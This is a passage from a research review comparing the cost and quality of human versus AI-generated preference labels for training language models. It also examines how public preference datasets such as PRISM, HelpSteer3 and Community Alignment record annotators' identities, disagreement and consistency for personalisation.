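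The synthetic column is also too low for personalised data, because the $0.0102 judge's prompt did not include a description of a user. Adding a 1,000-token profile to the prompt for each of its 32 votes would cost about $0.0093 per pair at the same rates, nearly doubling the price to about $6 for 300 comparisons. If the profile describes a real person, someone also has to recruit and interview that person, which adds back part of f.

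### Quality control, privacy and validation

Paying per task encourages shortcuts. Ganguli and colleagues found workers reusing a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a particular letter, changing only the letter each time. A common defence is to buy three labels for each pair and take the majority, which raises the price per pair from $1.30 to $3.90. In personalised data, disagreement between people may be genuine, so the developer has to ask the same person some questions twice instead. Repeating one question in ten would raise the price of the $130,000 dataset to $143,000.

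Recording who made each choice also requires consent, secure storage and limits on what the developer can release. Ganguli and colleagues collected conversations anonymously and ran a filter to remove addresses, phone numbers and similar details. This protected the workers but kept the researchers from studying how a worker's background related to the attacks. None of the prices above includes the cost of protecting privacy.

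For synthetic data, the main omission is the cost of checking the labels against people. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge that graded their trained models by having two of the researchers label 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time. They report no such check for the separate judge that made the preference labels. With only 50 comparisons, a measured agreement of 72% could be off by about 12 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 860 human labels, which at $1.30 each would cost roughly $1,120, more than the whole synthetic helpfulness dataset. Liu and colleagues describe recent work that uses a limited number of high-quality human labels to correct a large number of biased AI ones, and the price of the synthetic data should include those human labels too.

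Checking simulated individuals costs more, because the developer has to compare each one's choices with those of the real person. Fifty test comparisons from each of 1,000 people would cost $65,000. Testing only a sample of 100 people would cost $6,500, which is still about six times the price of the 100,000 synthetic comparisons.

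## Training experiments that compare human and synthetic preference data

Most earlier experiments used the same number of human and synthetic examples, which hides the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave both sources the same budget. At the prices they assumed, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons for helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

### Equal budgets for helpfulness

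Their November 2026 study used three open models that had not yet been trained as assistants: Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For every dataset and budget, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and then ran DPO on the full pairs. They tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both human and synthetic data. Because $100 buys only 76 human comparisons, they added a budget of $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, for human data alone. They ran every configuration twice, with different samples of the data.

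Each trained model then answered 2,048 new prompts. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the response that people had preferred in the original dataset. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. With this many prompts, chance can move a win rate by about two percentage points in either direction.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. At the same time, the share of Olmo's answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that the synthetic examples soon stopped adding anything new, because one 8-billion-parameter model wrote them all and one judge labelled them.

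By contrast, HelpSteer3, the best of the human sources, barely changed the models' performance at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

The $13,000 of human data and $100 of synthetic data contain almost the same number of examples, 10,000 and about 9,800. At roughly equal numbers of examples, then, the human data was better for two of the three models, and the synthetic data's advantage at small budgets comes from its lower price. That advantage doesn't depend much on the uncertain estimate of $1.30 per human comparison. Even at 13 cents each, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $1,300, several times the cost of enough synthetic data to get close to its peak performance.

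### Why the gap remained on summarisation

For summarisation, the human data came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100, which buys about 5,200 pairs. With human data, Olmo and Llama stayed near zero up to $1,000. Both rose sharply at $13,000, but neither matched its best result with synthetic data. Llama's best result was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

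Unlike Olmo and Llama, which had almost no ability to summarise before training, Qwen started with a win rate of 41%. Training it on 230 human comparisons cut that to 20%. It needed about 6,000 to recover its original win rate, and with 12,000, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still well below its peak with synthetic data. The researchers think that a small dataset can damage an existing ability before there is enough data to improve it.

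Price can't explain this gap, since 10,000 human examples did worse than the synthetic data at its best, and most of the synthetic gain came from about 5,000 examples. The responses might explain it, because the experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their prompts and responses as well as in who labelled them. The TL;DR summaries date from 2020, and the test compares each new summary with a preferred summary from the same collection. A model that learned to imitate those summaries perfectly would win about half the time, and the Llama and Qwen models trained on human data didn't win much more often than that. The synthetic summaries came from a much newer model, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had already trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on its summaries passes on some of its skill, whoever labels the pairs. Human labels on summaries from that newer model might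 have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

### Human data that made models worse

Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) had lower win rates than the untrained models in all three families. SHP's preferences are inferred from Reddit votes rather than direct comparisons. A comment counts as preferred if it outscored another comment on the same post despite being written later. Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score, but the models still did badly.

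Forum comments get votes for humor, visibility and fitting in with a community as well as for helpfulness, and they don't read like an assistant's answers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues had already found that neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement on SHP once they corrected for answer length.

Anthropic's helpfulness data ranked between SHP and HelpSteer3, even though it came from the same collection as the test prompts. HelpSteer3's annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines. The labelling method and the type of text labelled therefore mattered at least as much as whether people produced the labels.

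### When models both label and score

In this study, one language model, Qwen-3-32B, labelled the synthetic training data, and another, gpt-oss-20b, scored the trained models. To check gpt-oss-20b's scoring, two of the researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons per task. They also had a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, score a larger sample.

| Who is compared | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
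| The two researchers | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First researcher and scoring judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second researcher and scoring judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| Scoring judge and newer model | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The numbers in brackets are Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with each researcher about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. On summaries, the researchers agreed only 60% of the time, so matching them is a low standard. The researchers and the judge also worked from the same instructions, so the check shows that the judge applies those instructions roughly as a person would, but not that users would choose the same answers.

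Random scoring errors would shrink the differences between models without reversing them. If the judge picks the wrong answer in a quarter of comparisons, a true win rate of 70% appears as 60%, and a true gap of ten points between two models appears as five. Errors that the labelling and scoring models share are more serious. If both rate some quality more highly than people do, a model trained on the synthetic labels learns to produce more of that quality, which inflates its score relative to a model trained on human labels.

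The summarisation prompts make it likely that the two judges share errors. Both answered nearly the same opening question and applied the same criteria of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The scoring prompt also made brevity and clean formatting near-requirements, and gave no weight to whether a summary captured the poster's voice. The people who labelled the TL;DR data in 2020 did not use this rubric. Models trained on their labels wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, against 92 for models trained on synthetic data, so favouring brevity would probably help the models trained on synthetic data.

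The best-known bias of LLM judges, which favors long answers, can't explain the helpfulness result. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per answer, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3, yet the shorter answers won more often at every shared budget. Other shared biases could still have contributed. Having people compare the two groups' answers would test this directly, but Banerjee and colleagues did not do so. Two studies from 2023 did have people judge the trained models.

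### Two older experiments with human raters

Lee and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner test of the labels because humans and an AI labeled the same pairs. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, neither distinguishable from a tie. On prompts that tested harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the baseline.

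Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the two win rates against the baseline to 59% and 61%, but they remained close.

The reward models differed more than the final models. The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of held-out human choices about summaries, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 76.0% against 67.8%. Part of this gap is expected, because the test choices came from the same collections as the human training labels. Still, AI labels matched human ones on average quality but were worse at predicting particular human choices, and personalisation depends on such predictions.

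The other study, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), found that human labels were better. It built simulated annotators so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply, and compared them with crowdworkers. Human judges preferred the starting model, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, to OpenAI's Davinci003 in 44% of comparisons. Training it with PPO on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%. With labels from the standard simulator, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the figure was 43%.

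The researchers added the random flips deliberately, because real annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. They measured this disagreement as the average error of one annotation against a majority of three, which was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and only 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt. With labels from people or the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as training kept raising the reward. With GPT-4's labels they did not fall, which would have misled a researcher about how long to train. Because the noisy pool behaved more like people, it was better for research but worse as a source of training data.

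The synthetic labels that most improve average quality may therefore imitate human labelling poorly. The noisy pool didn't model human differences either, because it flipped labels at random instead of giving each annotator stable tastes.

AlpacaFarm also shows how much human and simulated scores can differ. People gave ChatGPT a win rate of 53% and the fine-tuned LLaMA 44%, a gap of about nine points. The simulated annotators gave the same two models 61% and 37%, a gap of about 25 points. These annotators are several generations old, but errors of this size could create or hide the 13-point difference between Llama's human and synthetic summaries.

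### Mixing at random and choosing what people label

Synthetic data is better at small budgets, and human data is sometimes better at large ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of the two with $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic data is so cheap that it still outnumbered the human data. For helpfulness, a 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and a 99/1 split buys 9,900 and about 12,700. On nearly every model and task, the mixtures did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and in several cases worse than both. Llama's mixed summarisation runs scored 52% to 56%, below both its human result of 59% and its synthetic peak of 72%.

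Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from combining human and synthetic labels. A summarisation model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other researchers report clear gains from combining human and AI labels, but they choose which pairs people look at. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have a language model label every pair. They train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. Pairs near the top fit the patterns the reward model has learned, and their labels are probably right. Pairs near the bottom are hard cases or likely mistakes, and people label a selection of them. The researchers then train a new reward model on the corrected pairs and the AI labels most likely to be right, and repeat the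 process.

On Anthropic's dialogues and the TL;DR summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling using 6% to 7% of the human labels. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

The number of mistakes that human labels correct depends on which pairs people check. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong, and the budget covers 700 human labels. Checking 700 random pairs would correct about 140 mistakes. Checking the 700 most doubtful pairs would correct 350 if half of them are wrong. The next reward model can then generalize from the corrected labels to similar pairs that nobody checked.

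The results on mixing and routing are compatible because the methods differ. Banerjee and colleagues added separate synthetic conversations to human ones, so the mixture combined two styles of response and left every AI mistake in place. Routing keeps one pool of responses and corrects the labels most likely to be wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also reports better results from using human labels to correct an AI judge's general bias than from pooling human and AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next.

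Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, use a learned method to decide which comparisons people should label, and use AI labels for the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, adopt this split and ask whose comparisons should get the human labels.

The largest dataset to combine human and synthetic preference data contains 40 million preference pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered the pairs from public datasets and checked them in two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code when necessary. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. After training a reward model on these labels, the researchers found pairs resembling its mistakes and labelled those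 next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs without further human work.

The curated set had 26 million pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the study. Quantity alone does not explain this result, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the dataset did not improve on the researchers' starting model.

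They also tested the components separately in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the language models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above unguided filtering, at little extra cost. In another test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 when annotators followed the full protocol.

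Most of the human contribution thus came from slow checking with tools, which could include other language models, and little came from people's first reactions. Such checking helps on the benchmarks, since several test factual accuracy, mathematics or code. They are weaker evidence of whether people are better judges of taste. They also score reward models, not the assistants trained with them, and Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant.

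### Using AI ratings to decide how many people to ask

A developer can also use AI ratings to decide how many people should label each pair. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of responses to 100 PRISM prompts, scoring each response from 1 to 100. Some participants read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. GPT-4o rated each response ten times in each format.

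People tended to agree with one another more when the AI ratings of the two responses were further apart. The correlation was modest, 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio, but two other model families produced the same pattern. On the prompts with the widest AI gaps, a single rater picked the same winner as the full panel of about nine people 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 49% to 52%, no better than chance, on those with the narrowest gaps. The researchers suggest asking two people instead of three when the gap is wide, which saves about a third of the labelling cost on those prompts.

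This is sensible for a developer who wants one reliable majority label per pair. But for personalisation, the prompts with narrow gaps may be the most valuable, because people might disagree on them for lasting reasons. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to ask the same people again rather than add a third rater.

Xu and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. It reverses some AI labels that run strongly against the dominant pattern, without human review. Most of these labels are probably mistakes, but the method can't distinguish them from labels that correctly reflect an unusual preference.

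### Who benefits from a higher win rate

All of these comparisons average over people. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another. A model that wins 70% of comparisons in each group has the same overall win rate, 70%, as one that wins 80% in the large group and 30% in the small one. Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness score can't distinguish the two, because its judge isn't told who is asking. The judge is asked for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", so even a correct answer leaves out the preferences of everyone who disagrees with the majority.

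The study's small scale also limits what it can show about larger systems. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights in each. The generator was equally small and far weaker than the models a large developer could use in late 2026. A stronger generator might raise the plateau reached with synthetic data or change the cost of reaching it, but it wouldn't necessarily make the labels suit a wider range of people.

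AI labels may be worst for people with unusual preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo, 2026) reports that preferred and rejected responses form distinct clusters in a language model's internal activations, even without preference training. Training on standard preference data strengthened this separation for similar preferences, but erased it when the target preferences differed from the ones the model had learned. Galatolo therefore suggests that models trained this way are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. A few labels from those people may still help a lot. Using these activations, a simple classifier needed at most 500 labelled pairs to label more than 50,000 others, and models trained on the resulting dataset did better than models trained directly on the few labelled pairs.

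Ding and colleagues measure how the benefits of replacing synthetic preference labels are distributed across personas. An AI model predicts each persona's choices, and the researchers replace a limited share of those predictions with the persona's recorded choices. They score each persona's labels as one minus the average squared error, and report both the overall average and the result for the worst-served tenth of personas. In their African collection, AI predictions alone scored 81.9% on average and 77.1% for the worst-served tenth. Replacing a random fifth of the labels raised these scores to 85.5% and 81.8%. Replacing the fifth with the largest errors, as estimated using other models, raised them instead to 90.4% and 87.5%.

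The recorded choices in these collections are synthetic, so the experiment shows how the allocation works but doesn't measure how much real groups would gain. When the researchers instead gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, that tenth received more than a third of the purchased labels. Its score rose by nine to ten points, while the overall average and the score of the worst-served tenth fell.

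## What existing preference datasets record about the people in them

To find out whether synthetic labels suit people with unusual preferences, researchers need to know who made each human choice and what else that person chose. Most public preference datasets leave this out. Of the nine in the table, six contain human preferences, UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's preferences, and P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM contain the choices of simulated users.

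| Dataset | Size | Who labelled | IDs and traits released | Labels per person | Annotators per prompt | Same question asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 comparisons | 115 people | Neither | Unknown | 1 | No |
| TL;DR | About 179,000 comparisons | Hired annotators | IDs only | Varies | Several for some prompts | None known |
| SHP | About 385,000 pairs | Reddit voters | Neither | Unknown | Unknown number of voters | No |
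| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | No people involved | All from one model | One model | No |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 people | Countries only, as totals | About 20 to 30 on average | 3 to 5, of whom 3 count | None known |
| PRISM | 27,172 sets of rated responses | 1,500 people | IDs and detailed profiles | Median 19 | 1 | None known |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people | IDs and demographics | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | None known |
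| P-SOUPS | About 53,000 comparisons | Simulated users | Assigned tastes | Thousands | Every simulated user | Answer never changes |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 prompts, eight responses each | Simulated users built from reward models | Each user's formula | Unlimited | Any number | Answer never changes |

PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), has the fullest profiles. It links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and to the participant's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country. Participants also described, in their own words, their values and how an AI should behave. *EpiPersona* (2026) calls such data "exceedingly difficult" to collect and names PRISM and Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers, as two of the few public sources with several records per user.

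### How datasets lose track of annotators

Of the 115 people who labelled Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless"), 28 did most of the labelling, according to Zhang and colleagues. If those 28 shared a taste, models trained on the data will have learned it as the human preference. Outsiders can't check, because the release has no annotator IDs and only one person labelled each prompt. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for varied preferences, treats HH as a relatively homogeneous control case, partly because it has no demographic annotations. But the annotators may still have disagreed a great deal, since missing annotations only keep researchers from seeing their differences.

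HelpSteer3 collected more information about disagreement but discarded much of it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three scores closest to one another and averaged them. If those three differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. If five people gave scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, this method would keep the first three scores and record the second response as better, although two of the five people preferred the first response.

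The dataset's high agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89, was calculated after this filtering, so it doesn't show how much annotators agreed at first. Wang and colleagues also gave annotators shared guidelines, such as checking whether code contained enough comments. Two annotators with different tastes should give the same label if both follow these guidelines. That suits a developer who wants one reliable standard, but even a release with annotator IDs would then reveal little about personal taste.

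SHP uses a single score for each Reddit comment that already combines many users' votes, so it doesn't record how each person voted. UltraFeedback contains no human preferences because GPT-4 made all its labels. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to answer as it does.

### Which correlations are missing

Each gap in the table makes it impossible to estimate some link between a person and their preferences.

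| Link | Data needed | Human datasets that have it |
|---|---|---|
| A personal trait and a preference | Traits attached to each choice | PRISM, Community Alignment |
| One person's choices on different prompts | An ID that stays with the annotator | TL;DR, PRISM, Community Alignment |
| The same choice on two occasions | The identical comparison, repeated after a delay | None known |
| Who a person is and what they ask | Traits, prompts the person wrote, and prompts that many people answer | Community Alignment; PRISM in part |
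| One taste and another in the same person | Many comparisons per person, in which each quality varies separately | Community Alignment and PRISM in part |
| A taste and the choices that would reveal it | Responses that differ in the relevant way | Community Alignment for some values |

Without repeated judgments from the same people, researchers can't distinguish a lasting difference between two people from a momentary one. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, came closest to filling this gap. After two years, they showed 530 returning PRISM participants the instructions for an AI that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. This suggests that the preferences were stable, but agreeing with one's old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and it is a different task from choosing between responses.

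The participants also talked to four models at once, scored each from 0 to 100 and ranked them. They ranked their highest-scoring model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In almost a third of trials, their two answers about the same conversations disagreed on which model was best. This figure reflects the difference between scoring and ranking as well as real indecision. A direct test would show people the same pair of responses weeks later, with the order reversed for half of them.

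PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody else rated the answers to them, so a difference in what people ask can look like a difference in taste. Suppose people of all ages prefer a cautious answer 80% of the time on medical questions and 40% of the time on other questions. If half of older people's questions are medical, but only a tenth of younger people's are, older people will choose caution 60% of the time overall and younger people 44%. The data would show a 16-point age gap although age has no effect on taste. Researchers can adjust for topic, but two people who both ask about medicine may still ask very different questions. A cleaner test needs shared prompts whose answers everyone rates, alongside prompts that people write themselves.

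HelpSteer3 has a different problem. Its prompts come from logs of other people's conversations with chatbots, so the person who judged an answer is almost never the person who wanted it. Datasets are also hard to compare because they cover different topics. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users make claims and found that those in HH are mostly about facts, while those in Community Alignment are more often about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. If annotators disagree more in one dataset than in the other, the reason could be the questions, the people or both.

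Correlations between tastes are even harder to estimate. Someone who likes short answers may also like blunt ones, and a personalised model could use one taste to guess the other. But if the short responses in a dataset are usually also blunt, choosing a short response doesn't show which quality the person wanted. To separate the two, a dataset also needs responses that are short and hedged, or long and blunt. PRISM is of little use for studying brevity, because its models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

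Measuring the correlation between two tastes also takes many comparisons per person. Suppose half of a population choose the shorter answer 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, the same split holds for blunt answers, and the true correlation between the two tastes is 0.6. With five comparisons per person for each taste, chance variation in people's choices would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.29. With 20 comparisons for each, it would be about 0.48. Half of PRISM's participants made 19 or fewer comparisons across all subjects.

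Simulated users can't fill this gap. Dong and colleagues describe P-SOUPS as combining three pairs of opposing preferences in every possible way, which makes eight personas. This design makes a preference for one quality unrelated to a preference for any other across a full set of personas. In PersonalLLM, the correlations come from the reward models used to simulate the users. Simulated users in both datasets are also perfectly consistent, so a given true correlation looks stronger in them than in people.

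### When no response matches what people want

Even a dataset that records annotator IDs, traits and repeated judgments can't show a person's taste if the responses being compared don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by comparing the answers people choose with the answers models write.

The survey covered 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited each national sample to match the population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four possible answers to each prompt. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers hand-picked the other three from the same model's output so that two took opposite sides on some value and the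 third was balanced.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy. The dataset's researchers chose these dimensions after asking about 200 people in each country to judge answers and write their own. The two dimensions distinguished those people's preferences especially well.

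The researchers scored each traditional answer as 0, each balanced one as 0.5 and each secular-rational one as 1, then averaged each participant's scores. They scored survival and self-expression the same way. Participants varied widely within every country, and the pattern was similar across countries. Because most of the variation was within countries, telling a simulator only where someone lives would help little with these prompts.

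The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people had preference scores in the models' range, meaning that they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The other 59% made choices that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of any model. The 41% figure doesn't measure how many people would get their favourite answer from a model.

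Some of this variation between people may be noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, and the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. Someone who picked answers at random would have about five scored choices per dimension. Such people's averages would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so some would look traditional and others secular without having either preference. Splitting each person's answers into two halves and correlating the halves across people would show how much of the spread is real.

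The models' lack of variety doesn't depend on this question. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model at its normal level of randomness. On average, only 15% of these sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented answer. Models in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the datasets in the table contain answers from models of that age or older.

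PRISM uses 21 different models, but different models can write similar answers, so participants may not always have a real choice. After the opening turn, participants choose between two answers from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these answers are more alike in style and content than those in the opening turn, and that participants' scores for them differ less.

### Asking for answers that differ

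As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. In ordinary sampling, a model writes each answer without access to the others, so it can give its most typical answer four times. The researchers instead used the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" to have one model write all four in a single pass, so each answer could depend on those before it.

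The instruction doesn't mention religion, family or security, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. Ordinary sampling would need at least 23 answers per prompt to reach the same 60%, far more than an annotator could compare.

The researchers tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn by having GPT-4o label pairs of answers to PRISM's prompts as someone devoted to a single value would. They then trained models on the labels and had GPT-4o, in the same role, compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on PRISM's original answers won 53% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the value. It won 70% to 96% when trained on deliberately varied answers from a single model.

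The other fine-tuning methods also improved. The one clear failure was steering the small model towards survival values with only examples in its prompt, which worked worse than it did with PRISM's answers. The same judge did both the labelling and the scoring, but this matters less here than it would in a test of whether the models please people, because the judge stayed the same while the answers changed. The experiment shows that varied answers let a model learn a consistent preference, but real people are less consistent than this judge.

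The researchers used the method to build and release Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. These annotators are separate from the 15,000 survey participants. They worked through a labelling company, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and were instructed to rely only on their own opinions. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was the model's default. In later turns, all four were deliberately varied.

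Annotators began with prompts that the researchers supplied and then wrote their own. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's written explanation of the choice. When responses differ in several ways, an explanation such as "it was shorter" can help identify which difference mattered to the annotator.

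The sample is still far from representative. In India 69% of the annotators were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the labelling software. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, and annotators with less education were hard to find. In autumn 2025 the researchers ran a second round of collection to reach groups that the first had missed. They also marked out a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education.

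The varied answers have limits too. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of them, so they cover only the values that this model produces when asked for diversity. About 40% of test sets lacked a traditional answer. Ten annotators per prompt are also few, since a five-to-five split could come from a population in which 75% prefer one answer. Finally, a standard reward model's ranking depends on which answers people compare, so training one model for everybody on these sets may produce a different ranking than training on ordinarily sampled answers would.

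### Measuring disagreement, consistency and minority users

If people mostly agree, a dataset leaves little to personalise, even if it has varied answers and annotator IDs. Dong and colleagues propose several ways to check this before training a model. They measure disagreement by counting the pairs on which any user departs from the others, and the pairs on which at least 30% depart from the majority. They calculate how often each person's choice matches the majority vote, and class anyone below 50% as a minority user. They also measure how consistently each person gives the same answer when asked again.

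| Dataset | Users analysed | Any disagreement | At least 30% disagree | Users' match with majority | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect |

In P-SOUPS, opposing tastes cancel out, so a majority vote is barely better than chance at predicting any user's choice. Disagreement in PersonalLLM is more ordinary, but one user matches the majority only 33% of the time. The five TL;DR annotators are all close to the majority. The measures predicted how much personalisation would help. Reward models that took account of the user gained most over a pooled model on P-SOUPS, and hardly anything on TL;DR.

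The share of pairs on which any users disagree depends heavily on how many users a dataset has, so comparing this share between datasets is risky. If each person independently departs from the usual answer 10% of the time, five people will disagree on about 41% of pairs and eight people on 57%. With a thousand people, almost every pair would count as controversial.

More seriously, annotators can disagree even if their tastes are the same. If five annotators with identical tastes labelled every pair, choosing at random on the 43% where they had no preference and picking the better answer 97% of the time on the rest, they would disagree on about 48% of pairs. At least 30% of them would depart from the majority on about 27% of pairs, and each would match the majority about 85% of the time. These figures are almost exactly those for TL;DR, although the hypothetical annotators have no differences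 to personalise for. The real annotators may well differ in lasting ways, but these measures can't show that unless the same people answer the same questions more than once.

Dong and colleagues put a question mark for consistency in TL;DR. Their estimate that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 comes from conventions for psychological questionnaires, where researchers look for a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 is a rough guess, because Cronbach's alpha measures how well a person's answers to several related questions agree, not whether the person would repeat one choice. The simulated users' consistency is known to be perfect, because the same formula or assigned taste determines the answer every time.

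Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) offer the simulated users in *PersonalLLM* as a difficult test for developing methods, without claiming that they closely resemble people. Image-recognition researchers likewise learned from unrealistic tasks, such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog. This use is fair as long as nobody treats a score on the test as a forecast of how well a method will work for real users.

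The threshold for minority users can also miss people. Suppose someone agrees with the majority on 90% of questions about facts and travel, but on only 20% of questions about religion. If religion comes up in a tenth of the prompts, this person matches the majority 83% of the time and doesn't count as a minority user. A single average can hide the disagreements that matter most to someone. Calculating the match separately for each topic would reveal them, but it requires many labels from each person. The TL;DR analysis may also miss differences between people, because it covers only the five who labelled the most, and people who do that much work may have learned to label alike.

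### Privacy, and tasks with little to personalise

Dataset makers have a good reason to withhold personal traits, which can make participants identifiable. Outside its samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, PRISM has about 900 participants from 33 country-specific studies, an average of 27 per country. Country, age, gender and religion together could easily single out one of them, and PRISM's profiles also include what people wrote about their values. Dong and colleagues list privacy among the main obstacles to collecting such data on a large scale, and note that researchers who gathered personal data from Reddit and Twitter could not release it.

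Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold annotator IDs than to withhold traits. With only a random number for each annotator and no profile, researchers can study one person's choices across prompts, how consistent they are, and which of their tastes go together. TL;DR already includes such numbers. Some risk remains because an ID connects everything a person wrote, so it could link a town mentioned in one prompt to an employer in a second and an illness in a third. The risk is much smaller when people label prompts that others wrote.

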